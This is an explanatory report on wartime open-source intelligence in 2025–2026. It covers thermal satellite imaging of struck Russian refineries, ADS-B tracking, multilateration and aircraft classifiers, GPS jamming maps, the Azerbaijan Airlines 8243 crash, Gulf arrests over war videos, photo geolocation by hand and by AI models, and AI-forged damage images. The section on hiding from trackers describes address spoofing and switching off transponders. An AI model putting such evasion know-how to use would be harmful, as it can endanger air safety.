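FIRMS pixels are too large to show whether a refinery fire is in a storage tank or a distillation unit, which heats crude oil and separates it by boiling point. A refinery can keep making petrol after losing a tank to a large fire, but damage to one distillation unit can stop production.

Meduza's *What really happens after Ukraine strikes a Russian oil refinery?* (2026) used sharper thermal images from the German company Constellr, with pixels 30 metres across. Distillation units run day and night at up to 400°C, so they cool visibly when they stop. To allow for the weather, the reporters measured how much warmer each pixel was than its surroundings, then compared this before and after a strike. If a unit was 8 degrees warmer than its surroundings before the strike and 5 degrees warmer afterwards, that counts as 3 degrees of cooling, even if a heatwave began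 in between.

At the Kstovo refinery, the main distillation unit cooled by 3 degrees between 19 and 23 May, which confirmed that the strike of 20 May had stopped it. The four other distillation units kept running. Industry sources later told Reuters that a June attack had damaged one of these, but it was still hot in July. Another unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol, had gone cold, which no one had reported. The strikes may have damaged it, or it may have run short of material to process. Even so, the refinery's total fuel output had not fallen much.

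The images of Moscow's Kapotnya refinery were harder to interpret. A drone set its main distillation unit on fire on 16 June, and an image from 27 July showed nearly all the processing units cold. Yet traders had been selling fuel from the refinery's rail station since late June. Sales reached 4,000 tonnes a day in August, compared with 5,500 in May.

Even that fall may not reflect lower output, because the government had reduced the share of fuel that companies must sell on the exchange from 15% to 10%. If companies sold only what the rule required, that change alone would have cut sales to about 3,700 tonnes. Either the plant was running again and had stopped briefly when the satellite passed, or the fuel came from somewhere else. Sergey Vakulenko, an energy specialist at the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, thought the second very unlikely. A few more images would probably have shown which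 was true, but each cost several thousand euros.

Mikula and Sabatini measured the brightness of the areas around refineries at night. After a refinery's first direct hit, light between 500 metres and a kilometre from its centre fell by about 30% and did not recover within a year. They found no similar drop around military bases or fuel depots that Ukraine had struck. The drop around refineries suggests lasting disruption to nearby businesses, but it does not show how much oil the refineries processed.

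### How much refining Russia lost

Ukraine attacked Russian refineries almost daily from late October 2026, after a lull of about two weeks that followed President Trump's announcement of an energy ceasefire. On 10 November Reuters put the capacity of the affected refineries at about 300,000 tonnes a day, but estimated the actual cut in processing at no more than 200,000. A refinery can count as "affected" even if most of it still works.

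By 18 November, Reuters' two industry sources thought that processing had fallen to about 400,000 tonnes a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*. Their figures support several very different percentages:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Fall in the average for November so far, compared with September and October | 5–10% |
| Fall in daily processing since late October | 45% |
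| National capacity belonging to affected refineries | 54% |
| National capacity not in use (calculated from the same figures) | About 57% |

On 16 November, YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026) reported President Zelensky's claim that 55% of Russia's capacity was out of action. That is close to the figures in the third and fourth rows, but neither figure measures what the November strikes achieved. The third row counts the whole capacity of refineries that may have been partly working, and the fourth includes the roughly 25% of capacity that was already idle at the end of October.

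The 45% fall also depends on the starting point. Refining was unusually high in late October because refineries had recovered during the lull. Compared with the average for September and October, 400,000 tonnes a day would be a fall of only about a quarter.

The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated that Russia was refining 2.6 to 2.7 million barrels of oil a day on 23 November, about half the level of 30 October and the lowest in more than 20 years, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026). That is about 360,000 tonnes a day, within roughly 10% of Reuters' estimate from five days earlier. Rystad combines satellite images with tanker movements, data on crude supplies and information from industry sources. Some of those sources may also have spoken to Reuters, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

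Capacity losses from strikes can be brief. In mid-September 2025 Ukrainian strikes had put 1.6 million barrels a day of capacity out of action, Meduza reports. By late October capacity was back to normal, although the strikes had become only slightly less frequent, so an estimate for one bad week is a poor guide to a whole season.

### Pictures of occupied Crimea

Satellite companies have released images of these strikes much more freely than images from the Gulf. In June 2026, while Vantor was withholding pictures of American bases there, Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, published Vantor images from occupied Crimea and the roads leading to it. They showed an oil depot burning in Kerch on 20 June, a damaged bridge at Henichesk with new crossings beside it, and a damaged checkpoint near Dzhankoi. Airbus also gave the press a picture of the Novokuybyshevsk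 refinery taken on 31 October, after Ukrainian strikes.

This is consistent with Vantor's policy, which protects American and allied forces but not Russian ones. The pictures could still help an attacker. An image of the new crossings at Henichesk shows that the route is still open despite the strike on the bridge, and it shows where to strike next. Ukraine can probably buy such images anyway, so publication may add little to what it knows. But by publishing images of Russian-held territory, the companies accepted a risk that they cited as a reason for withholding images elsewhere.

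It also makes damage in different wars hard to compare. A count of pictures published in June would have included burning depots in Crimea but few recent American images of Gulf bases, regardless of the real damage in each place.

Russia has no influence over the satellite imagery company Vantor, so it has to use concealment on the ground. On 22 June, several vehicles on the Kerch bridge produced smoke to cover the roadway and structure. Smoke can obscure optical images but not radar images.

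## Aircraft tracking data before and during strikes

Nobody can control who receives the ADS-B radio signals that aircraft broadcast near a damaged base, even if a satellite company withholds its pictures of the base. But outsiders have to infer any damage from how the aircraft behave.

### How receivers find an aircraft

The position in an ADS-B message comes from navigation satellites, usually the American GPS network. Each message also carries a 24-bit address unique to the aircraft, which a pilot can't easily change, though the crew can choose a new call sign for every flight. The messages do not name the operator or the model, so tracking websites look up the address in databases that hobbyists and aviation agencies maintain.

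The signals travel in nearly straight lines, so low aircraft drop below the horizon closer to the receiver than high ones do. A receiver at sea level can pick up an airliner at 11,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, but it can pick up a helicopter at 150 metres from only about 50 kilometres away.

Some aircraft do not broadcast a position but still answer air traffic radar with their identity and height. Volunteers' receivers can locate these aircraft by multilateration, which compares when the same signal reaches each receiver. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches receiver A 100 microseconds before receiver B, the aircraft is 30 kilometres closer to A. The points that fit this difference form a curve on the map. A third receiver gives another curve, and the aircraft is where the two cross. The receivers' clocks must agree closely, because an error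 of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres.

The tracking website Flightradar24 used to need four receivers to locate an aircraft by multilateration and now needs three. Three are enough in principle if the aircraft reports its own height. The method cannot locate an aircraft that transmits nothing.

### Software that sorts aircraft

Most of the sorting needs no machine learning. A program can label an aircraft as a KC-135 tanker by looking up its address, and can find any aircraft sending 7700, the code for a general emergency. ADS-B Exchange also marks some aircraft as "interesting". Most of these belong to police forces or carry patients, according to *Using Autoencoders To Learn Interesting Features For Detecting Surveillance Aircraft* (2018).

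Looking up an aircraft by its address fails if the address is false or missing from the databases. In *Classi-Fly*, Strohmeier, Lenders and colleagues (2019) therefore trained programs to recognise an aircraft's role from its movements. They collected data on 182,325 flights by 6,014 aircraft in eight categories, including 402 tankers and 403 civil surveillance aircraft. For each aircraft they took 12 measures, such as climb rate, turning speed and length of flight. They divided the usual range of each measure into ten bands and calculated the share of the aircraft's readings in each band, which gave 120 numbers per aircraft.

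The main test used only aircraft with at least 30 recorded flights. The group kept a fifth of these aircraft out of the training data, and a random forest put 86.7% of that fifth in the right category. In an experiment with another type of model, accuracy was 88% with a minimum of 50 flights per aircraft, just over 80% with a minimum of five, and 61% with no minimum. The method therefore works best on aircraft that fly often under the same address.

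Even an accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than correct matches when it searches for a few tankers among thousands of other aircraft. Averaged over the eight categories, the random forest correctly identified 86.1% of the aircraft in a category and excluded 97.7% of those outside it. If those averages held for tankers, a search for 400 of them among the 87,000 aircraft in the group's original sample would find about 350 and produce about 2,000 false alarms.

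The group also tried the classifier on 1,066 aircraft that were in no database. It classified about half of them confidently, and 305 of the 316 it labelled as airliners were airliners. It labelled none as tankers, so this trial shows little about its ability to find a hidden tanker.

Reporters at BuzzFeed News had already used a random forest to look for government spy planes over the United States. They trained it on almost 100 known FBI and Homeland Security aircraft and 500 randomly chosen ones, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The model relied most on turning rates, because spy planes fly in tight circles. Skydiving planes also circle, so they caused false alarms.

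### The tankers and the decoy of June 2025

On the night of 15–16 June 2025, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an unusual number of American tanker aircraft crossed the Atlantic together. ItaMilRadar's *Unusual Surge in USAF Tanker Flights from the U.S. to Europe* (2025) reported more than 20, which landed at bases in Spain and Germany. TWZ (2025) reported at least 28, and The Aviationist (2025) about 30.

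Observers disagreed about the tankers' purpose. ItaMilRadar, an Italian website that tracks military flights, said it did not know whether they had anything to do with the war. Militarnyi's *US is Sending Tanker Aircrafts to Europe* (2025) linked them to an air exercise in Finland that began the same day. The case for a strike rested partly on the number of tankers. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found that a large bombing operation needs more than 25 (cited in The National, 2025), and by 19 June about 50 were in Europe or the Middle East. The United States therefore had enough tankers to bomb Iran, but the flight data could not show whether it would.

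The bombers set out two days later. At about 03:13 UTC on 21 June, eight KC-135 tankers left Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma and flew towards Missouri, where the Air Force keeps its B-2 stealth bombers. Flightradar24's *Following the fuel* reports that they turned west just south of the B-2s' base and that the leading tanker became the most tracked flight in the world. More tankers then took off from California. The watchers could not see any bombers but inferred from the tankers that B-2s were heading west.

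The United States had sent bombers west as a decoy. Seven other B-2s were flying east towards Iran with dozens of tankers, and none of them appeared on Flightradar24. The first public trace of this force was a group of at least six KC-135 tankers, which appeared west of Crete on their way back at about 03:35 UTC on 22 June. The B-2s sent neither ADS-B nor older transponder signals, so multilateration could not have found them either.

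The data on the westbound tankers were accurate, but the Air Force could choose which tankers transmitted and thereby influence what people inferred about the bombers. Anyone relying on public trackers had almost a week's notice that a strike was possible, but was watching the wrong aircraft on the night it happened.

Later evidence supports the view that the earlier deployment was for the strike. In *AMC and AFGSC commanders recognize tanker support for Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025), the Air Force's Air Mobility Command thanked crews at bases including MacDill in Tampa and McConnell in Wichita. ItaMilRadar had seen tankers leave both cities on 15–16 June. The list also includes Altus and Travis, the base in California, so the Air Force may also have been thanking the decoy's crews.

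### The build-up before 28 February 2026

The build-up to the next war was visible for longer. NZCity's *Tracking the US military build-up ahead of possible Iran attack* maps heavy transport flights to Europe and the Middle East from 13 January. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Amasses More Airpower in Middle East with Dozens of Fighters* reports that 18 F-35 fighters left RAF Lakenheath in England for the region on 16 February and that six F-22s crossed the Atlantic the next day. The magazine combined tracking data with air traffic radio and spotters' photographs because tracking alone can miss fighters. Two days before the war, The Aviationist (2026) was still reporting tankers escorting fighters to Lakenheath.

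One of the most informative movements was that of a single RC-135, an aircraft that intercepts radio signals. It had been flying from Al Udeid in Qatar but moved to Crete, where it was less exposed to Iranian missiles. The move makes sense if commanders expected retaliation or feared that Iran would strike first. It did little to threaten Iran, whereas sending fighters towards the country could have been a threat meant to strengthen the American position in the nuclear talks.

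Analysts who knew which forces had arrived still could not tell how long a campaign would last. On 24 February, CSIS judged in *U.S. Military in the Middle East* (2026) that the force could carry out punitive strikes but lacked the logistics for an extended air campaign. The bombing that began four days later lasted more than five weeks. The assessment may have been right at the time, because supplies kept arriving afterwards. Misbar (2026), an Arabic fact-checking site, tracked dozens of American cargo, tanker and surveillance aircraft across the Atlantic on 3–4 April.

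### Closed skies and diverted flights

Flightradar24's *Airspace closures following Israeli and US strikes on Iran* (2026) records airliners reacting to the first strikes before Iraq had issued any notice closing its airspace. At 07:05 UTC on 28 February, flights were leaving Iraqi airspace or circling outside it, and within ten minutes the skies over Iran, Iraq, Jordan and Israel were mostly empty. Flightradar24 went offline for part of that day, according to bne IntelliNews' *FlightRadar24 goes down as US-Israeli strikes ground global flights* (2026).

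The data also showed when airports reopened. On 2 March, 16 Etihad flights left Abu Dhabi in about three hours before departures stopped again. By 5 March airlines were using Muscat, in Oman, as a base for relief flights.

A diverted flight can help establish when an attack happened. On 5 March drones hit the airport at Nakhchivan, in Azerbaijan, but the time of the attack was not yet public. An Azerbaijan Airlines flight bound for the airport turned back towards Baku at 07:23 UTC, which suggests that controllers or the airline already knew of the attack. The diversion did not show which part of the airport the drones had hit.

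Inferring damage from a closed airport is even harder. No Qatar Airways flight left Doha for about a week, but Qatar had closed its whole airspace, so flights would have stopped even if the runway was intact. Flights circled near Dubai on 7 March after reports of an attack close to the airport. The government's media office said people had seen debris from an interception, which the flight data could neither confirm nor refute. A better sign of runway damage would be one airport staying shut after its neighbours reopened, or aircraft avoiding one of two runways. Even then, an analyst would need a picture to rule out an unexploded bomb or a broken radar.

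### Military aircraft in trouble

On 12 March an American KC-135 crashed in western Iraq after an incident involving a second tanker. All six crew members died (Toropin, Finley and Kim, 2026). The second aircraft transmitted emergency code 7700 and landed at Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv at 18:35 UTC, according to Misbar. Flight data identified the aircraft as 63-8017, but only a photograph showed that part of its tail fin was missing, according to The Aviationist.

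US Central Command said the incident happened at about 2 p.m. Eastern Time. Misbar converts this to 19:00 UTC, which would mean that the damaged tanker landed before the incident. American clocks had gone forward four days earlier, so the correct time is 18:00 UTC, or 35 minutes before the landing. The tracking data fit that sequence but do not show what caused the incident. Central Command ruled out hostile and friendly fire, while Iraqi armed factions said they had shot the aircraft down.

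A missing signal is weaker evidence than an emergency code. In May 2026 Iran's Fars news agency cited public flight data showing a KC-135 sending the emergency code 7700 and then disappearing over Qatar, according to the Miami Herald. IBTimes UK's *US Air Force KC-135R Stratotanker Issues Emergency Squawk 7700* (2026) reports that the tanker was in an area of heavy jamming and that nobody had confirmed a crash. The tanker might also have flown too low for the nearest receiver, or its crew might have switched off the transmitter.

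The search for the crew of an F-15E that Iran shot down in early April became public through videos on social media, which showed American rescue aircraft flying low over southern Iran, according to The Aviationist's *Mission to Recover Downed F-15E Aircrew* (2026). Aircraft flying that low over a country with few volunteer receivers would be hard to track even with their transmitters on.

### Ways to hide from trackers

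Switching off the transmitter is the most effective countermeasure, but it makes collisions more likely in airspace shared with airliners. This is one reason military aircraft often stay visible on routine flights. On 3 November 2026, Sputnik Arabic's *رصد 4 طائرات أمريكية على الأقل للتزود بالوقود جوا فوق منطقة الخليج* (2026) reported at least four American tankers over the Gulf on Flightradar24. Flightradar24 says military aircraft appear there "because they want to." Some may stay visible to send a message, which could deter an enemy or provoke one.

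Aircraft owners can also ask tracking websites not to display their flights, or register aircraft through shell companies. Strohmeier and colleagues consider neither effective against someone who can locate aircraft independently, because the aircraft still broadcast their signals. They think changing an aircraft's address at random would work better, since it would prevent anyone from linking one flight to the next.

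A business jet seems to have used a false address on the same November day. It left Rome shortly after 01:10 UTC, landed in Tehran about three hours and 20 minutes later, and stayed for about eight hours. Cenciotti (2026) reports in *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran* that the address came from Italy's block but matched no known aircraft. ItaMilRadar noticed the flight anyway. The false identity hid the jet's owner but not its route, and an address with no history probably made an Italian flight to Tehran look more suspicious.

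Interference with satellite navigation affects every aircraft nearby. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, which can make an aircraft broadcast the wrong position. In June 2025, spoofing made airliners appear to be over Iran. A common sign of spoofing is several aircraft appearing to fly perfect circles in the same place.

Multilateration can correct such errors because it doesn't use the position that the aircraft broadcasts. In May 2025, Flightradar24 used it for 7% of the flights it would normally have tracked by ADS-B. But three receivers must pick up the aircraft's signal at once, which is often impossible over a war zone.

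### How jamming becomes a map

Aircraft also broadcast how accurate they believe their position to be. The website GPSJAM collects these reports over 24 hours, divides the map into hexagons and colours each one by this formula, which GPSJAM's *FAQ* explains:

percentage = 100 × (bad − 1) / (good + bad)

"Bad" is the number of aircraft in the hexagon that reported low accuracy, and "good" is the number that reported high accuracy. Subtracting one from the bad count prevents a single faulty instrument from colouring a quiet area. A hexagon is green below 2%, yellow from 2% to 10%, and red above 10%. If three of 30 aircraft report low accuracy, the result is (3 − 1)/30, or 6.7%, and the hexagon is yellow. If five do, the result is 13.3% and the hexagon is red.

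Some red hexagons on the map have causes other than jamming. Over Texas, they appear when military training aircraft manoeuvre so sharply that their antennas lose the satellite signals. The areas with the worst jamming may also be blank, because airliners avoid them. A red area near a front is therefore only a rough sign that someone is using jammers, perhaps to protect a site from drones, and it doesn't show whether a drone got through.

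These maps can miss spoofing, because a spoofed navigation system may still report high accuracy. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, examined 607 million messages from around Korea and Japan. Their program flagged aircraft that seemed to move faster than 650 metres a second, then checked whether the reported position was off the aircraft's track or a receiver's clock had caused the error. It confirmed 3,065 false positions during a period when an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS near Seoul. More than 99% of those positions had high accuracy ratings.

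The program looked only for sudden jumps in position, and ordinary jamming often removes the position altogether, so this does not mean the usual maps miss 99% of interference. But the program found 250 clusters of affected aircraft during the warning period and none in the four weeks before it, which is good evidence that it was detecting something real.

### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, with 67 people on board. It crashed near Aktau, across the Caspian Sea in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of them. AvioRadar's *Possibility that Russian air defense shot down Azerbaijan Airlines plane* reports that the Russian aviation regulator first suggested a bird strike.

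Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* sets out the tracking data and summarises Kazakhstan's preliminary report of February 2025, which used the aircraft's flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Tracking data | Preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| 04:25–04:37 | Heading but no position | Crew reports losing both GPS systems |
| 04:37–05:13 | False positions or no data | Crew abandons two landings |
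| 05:13–06:07 | Height, speed and heading but no position | Two bangs; all three hydraulic systems fail |
| 06:07–06:28 | Correct positions | Crew steers with the engines; aircraft crashes |

Flightradar24 filled the gap before 06:07 by working backwards from the first correct position. If an aircraft has been flying due east at 600 kilometres an hour, then a minute earlier it was 10 kilometres further west. Repeating this step with each recorded heading and airspeed gives a probable path. The errors grow the further back the calculation goes, because airspeed does not include the wind. An uncorrected steady wind of 20 knots would shift the position by about 33 kilometres over those 54 minutes.

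According to UNN's *The flight of the Azerbaijan Airlines plane over the shooting zone*, the reconstructed path passed over Urus-Martan, near Grozny, where Radio Liberty had geolocated two videos of air defences firing at drones. The path alone is too uncertain to place the aircraft over one town, but the crew had just abandoned a landing at Grozny, so the aircraft must have been nearby.

The tracking data gave the public an early record of the jamming and of at least 75 minutes in which the crew could not hold a steady height or speed. They did not show what had hit the aircraft. Even the captain first reported a bird strike, at 05:15, and an explosion a minute later. Photographs of holes in the tail were much stronger evidence against a bird strike, and the preliminary report found that an external force had caused the damage. GlyphSignal's *Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243*, a copy of the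 Wikipedia article, states that a Russian surface-to-air missile caused it.

Jamming may have kept the flight in danger for longer, though it did not bring the aircraft down by itself, since airline crews train to fly without GPS. The crew had to ask for an approach using an older radio beacon, the cloud was low, and nearly 37 minutes passed between the report of lost GPS and the first bang.

Air defence crews can also use ADS-B to recognise an airliner, since they can receive the signal as easily as hobbyists can. Strohmeier and colleagues cite Iran's accidental shooting-down of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in January 2020 as a case where telling aircraft apart matters. The signal was a weak safeguard near Grozny, because flight 8243 broadcast false positions for several minutes and Flightradar24 then received almost nothing from it until 05:13. Keeping airliners out of the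 area is safer than relying on ADS-B. Airlines left Iraqi airspace before its official closure in February 2026, but controllers at Grozny had let flight 8243 attempt two landings.

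## Phone videos, automated location finding and forged images

Pictures from the ground, such as those of the holes in flight 8243's tail, often show details that tracking data cannot. Unlike satellite owners, the people who take these pictures can usually be arrested by the local police.

### Arrests in the Gulf

Qatar had arrested 194 people over online posts by 5 March 2026, less than a week into the war, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar arrests 194 for spreading rumors and misleading content online* (2026). Four days later the total was 313. Police in Abu Dhabi announced 109 arrests on 20 March and 375 on 8 April, though The National's *Live updates* (2026) noted that the second figure may include the first. Amnesty International's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts* reports at least 375 arrests across the United Arab Emirates.

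These totals include people who had filmed missile damage and others whom the police accused of spreading rumours, sympathising with Iran or posting fabricated footage, so the number who had filmed real damage is unknown. The authorities had little need to separate these groups, because the bans covered both genuine and false pictures.

*Criminalizing Truth* (2026), a joint statement by the Committee to Protect Journalists and other rights groups, says Qatari law allows up to five years in prison for resharing "rumours", and up to ten in wartime. Amnesty International reports that a man in Bahrain, whom it calls Ali, reposted a video of an attack on an American base and deleted it about three hours later. Police questioned him and let him go after he signed a pledge of loyalty. In April the government revoked his nationality without giving a reason, and in May it deported him.

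Officials also looked for pictures that nobody had posted. Police in the Emirates reportedly went door to door inspecting phones in areas that drones had hit. After a strike on a Saudi petrochemical complex, a worker shared photographs and deleted them almost at once, but officials still searched his phone and his colleagues' phones. The Emirates also asked Meta to restrict 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts for reporting on the conflict. Meta found that the posts did not break its rules but restricted the accounts anyway.

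The Emirati authorities cited security, which is a reasonable ground for banning videos of air defences at work. But the country's cybercrime law also forbids information that harms the "state reputation", and Amnesty International thinks the Gulf states were protecting their image as safe havens. Jim Krane, the energy specialist who stressed the economic motive, told Michigan Public that Dubai's business model was "taking a hammering". Iran's missile crews would learn very little from a picture of a scorched apartment tower, but it could easily put off a tenant or an investor.

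### Iran's internet shutdown

During the war of June 2025, Iranians reported the bombing widely on social media, and the government began restricting access only towards the second week. In 2026 the country was already offline. The authorities had cut almost all telephone and internet access on 8 January, during mass protests, according to CJR. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*, from a European broadcasters' fact-checking network, reported at the time that connectivity had fallen to about 1%.

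The shutdown began 51 days before the first American and Israeli bombs fell, so its original purpose cannot have been to hide bomb damage, but it did change which damage outsiders saw. Unlike in the Gulf, where police punished people after they had posted, most people in Iran could not post at all. Pro-government channels on the messaging app Telegram kept publishing videos, and much of what reached foreign investigators came from the government's supporters.

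### Finding the place and time by hand

Geolocation usually starts with a clue that narrows the search, such as a shop sign, a mountain ridge or the caption. The investigator then looks for an arrangement of fixed objects that appears in both the video and a satellite image. A water tower alone is weak evidence because there are thousands of them, but one beside a bend in the road, with a row of six trees opposite, probably exists in only one place.

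An investigator writing in New Lines Magazine worked out where a video of the bombed school in Minab was filmed by matching large trees and the outline of the building. While checking the result, the investigator found that someone on Telegram had already matched the same features and the pattern of the kerb. According to the article, three people reached the same coordinates independently. Their agreement is weaker evidence if one of them had seen another's answer first, but any reader can repeat the comparison.

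Shadows help establish the time of day. If a 6-metre lamp post casts an 8-metre shadow, the sun's angle above the horizon is arctan(6/8), or about 37 degrees. In Tehran at the March equinox, the sun is that high about two hours and 50 minutes before and after solar noon. The shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon. This method cannot distinguish one day from the next, because the sun's path changes too slowly.

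Investigators date a video by searching for earlier copies of it and for satellite images taken before and after the event. If a warehouse is intact in Monday's image and in ruins in Wednesday's, a genuine video of its destruction must have been filmed between the two. An old satellite image is often enough to find the location, since roads and hills seldom change, but dating fresh damage requires recent images, which the American companies stopped selling to the press.

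### What the software does

Jake Godin, the Bellingcat researcher, followed hundreds of YouTube channels during the Syrian civil war. A program can monitor channels continuously and save videos before anyone deletes them. It can also recognise reposts. One common method shrinks a frame to a grid of nine by eight grey pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 yes-or-no values. Two copies of the same clip will differ in only a few values, even after compression.

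This helps counter old footage with a new caption, which spreads quickly. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* estimated during the 2025 war that journalists had about 30 minutes to find genuine clips before unrelated videos swamped them.

Grouping different clips of one explosion is harder, because footage shot from two different streets looks nothing alike. A program can use posting times and place names to suggest a group, and the delay between flash and bang can help to test it. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a six-second delay means the camera was about two kilometres from the explosion. If the positions of two cameras are known, their distances from the explosion narrow its location to at most two points.

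Models that process both images and language can also guess a location directly from a photograph. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three general models with GeoSkill, a system built for the task, on two collections of photographs. The table gives the share of photographs that each placed within a given distance of the true location:

| Model | Im2GPS3k, within 10 km | Im2GPS3k, within 200 km | EarthWhere, within 10 km | EarthWhere, within 200 km |
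|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 48.8% | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen-3-VL-30B | 31.0% | 50.8% | 12.5% | 27.8% |
| GeoSkill | 27.1% | 56.3% | 18.7% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.5% | 23.6% | 9.3% | 11.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash placed only 29.2% of the Im2GPS3k photographs within 2,000 kilometres of their true locations. That is oddly low for a model that placed 18.5% within 10 kilometres, so it may often have failed to give usable coordinates. Newer models have since appeared, and the best of them would probably score higher.

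A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, so a success in this test can still leave a whole city to search. The best of the older methods listed in *SpotAgent* (2026) placed about 15% of the Im2GPS3k photographs within one kilometre of their true location. An error of up to one kilometre is still too large to show which building a missile hit.

Accuracy also varies by region. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which introduced the EarthWhere collection, tested 13 models and found scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. Web search did not reliably help when the picture contained few clues. In a 2025 CJR test, models were better at naming the place than the date, and a model that got the place wrong often got the date wrong too.

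In August 2025, Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* used 20 of its staff's holiday photographs and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only one to identify the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a beach, a hotel and a Ferris wheel. Several older models chose another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, and two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France. Most of the models invented something at least once, and even the best were sometimes confidently wrong.

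Pictures of war damage may be harder to locate than holiday photographs, because an explosion can remove the signs and rooflines that a model relies on. If a model placed one clip in three within 10 kilometres of its true location, a newsroom with 300 clips would get 100 useful starting points and 200 misleading ones, without knowing which were which. Someone would still have to check the suggestions, but the model could save time, because checking a correct one against a satellite image may take minutes, while searching a country from nothing can take days. Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, comparing the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one.

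### The American jet lost on 3 April

The first public signs that Iran had brought down an American fighter appeared on Telegram on 3 April 2026. The Fars news agency posted photographs of debris, and a channel linked to the Revolutionary Guards posted a photograph of an empty ejection seat. Godin was among those who began checking whether the pictures were real. Michigan Public does not report what he concluded, but other journalists explained the same day how they had done their own checks.

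An Iranian military spokesman said a new air defence system had shot down an F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter. But in *F-15E Down In Iran, Rescue Operation Ongoing (Updated)*, Newdick, Rogoway and Altman (2026) recognised the debris as parts of the wing and tail of an F-15E, which carries two people. A red band on the tail suggested the jet belonged to the 494th Fighter Squadron, based at RAF Lakenheath in England. The Aviationist (2026) also spotted the badge of the US Air Force in Europe.

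Newdick and colleagues then considered whether someone had altered the pictures or Iran had photographed an old wreck. They found no earlier crash in the region involving a jet from that squadron. But friendly fire had brought down three F-15Es over Kuwait earlier in the war, and at least one belonged to the same wing, so they could not rule out that the debris came from that incident.

Videos from Iran made the Kuwaiti explanation much less likely. Bowman and Brumfiel (2026), in *A U.S. jet goes down over Iran, a U.S. official confirms*, could not establish where the debris lay, but they matched one video, of an aircraft refuelling two helicopters at low altitude, to a bridge in Khuzestan province, about 160 kilometres inland. The United States is very unlikely to have sent rescue aircraft there for a jet that had crashed in Kuwait.

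Shortly after noon in Washington, CBS News reported that unnamed officials had confirmed the rescue of one crew member. About 18 hours after the first reports, the White House, the Pentagon and Central Command had still not commented. Their silence was easy to justify in this case, because the second crew member was missing and Iran was also looking for the crew. Militarnyi's *USA Launches Large-Scale Operation to Rescue Crew of Downed F-15E in Iran* reported that Iranian authorities were offering residents a reward for help with the search. American forces rescued the second airman nearly two days after the crash.

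Analysts could not tell where the jet had crashed from where the videos were filmed. They matched another clip of American helicopters to a place near Choram, in the province of Kohgiluyeh and Boyer-Ahmad, and many at first suspected that the jet had crashed in that province. On 5 April they matched pictures of the rescuers' improvised landing site to a spot just south of Isfahan, about 200 kilometres from Choram. War Mapper, a newsletter that maps conflicts, reports that the CIA had spread false information about where the missing airman was. Even without deception, a helicopter's correct position is weak evidence of where it is going, because rescue aircraft fly long routes.

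Identifying the individual aircraft took four months. In August Iran displayed the canopy and ejection seat in an underground exhibition, and markings on the wreckage showed the serial number 00-3000, according to The Aviationist (2026).

### The leaked photographs of the E-3

Photographs of the E-3 radar aircraft that Iran destroyed at Prince Sultan Air Base appeared on 29 March, two days after the attack. Rogoway (2026), in *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike (Updated)*, traced them to a Facebook page for US Air Force personnel. The photographer may well have been an American on the base, who would have had less to fear from the Saudi police than a local worker.

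BBC Verify confirmed where the photographs were taken by matching pylons, storage units and markings on the paving with satellite images. The aircraft's tail number was visible, and Flightradar24 had recorded the same aircraft in the air near the base on 18 March, so the photographs must have been taken between 18 and 29 March. American officials and Iranian media gave the more precise date of 27 March. With daily satellite images, BBC Verify could have established that date without relying on either government.

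Free satellite data had shown a fire at the base. The Aviationist's *Iranian Attack on Prince Sultan Air Base Reportedly Struck U.S. KC-135s* (2026) reports that Sentinel-2 detected a heat signature on a tanker parking area on 27 March. BBC Verify located a fire, apparently the same one, about 1,600 metres from the E-3. Someone with only the free images would have known about the attack but not the loss of the E-3.

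Central Command declined to comment on the photographs. On the day they appeared, Iran released satellite images of the aircraft before and after the strike, and these matched the view from the ground.

### Forged pictures of damage

Forgers made AI-generated scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv and downed F-35s in June 2025, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. There were many more in 2026. Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, reports that The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war with Iran in two weeks.

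The following examples come from DW's *Fact check* (2026), Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* and the American fact-checking site PolitiFact:

| Forgery | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Satellite image of a destroyed American radar "in Qatar" | Cars parked exactly as in an old picture of a base in Bahrain |
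| Satellite image of burning oil fields in Qatar | Visible watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model |
| Satellite image of smoke over the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar | Several nearly identical plumes |
| Satellite image of a strike on a painted outline of an aircraft in Iran | Meaningless coordinates and a hidden Google watermark |
| Aerial view of a destroyed American base in Kuwait | No match with any real base there, and a hidden Google watermark |
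| Video of the sinking of the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* | Lines on the ship that differ from those in real pictures |

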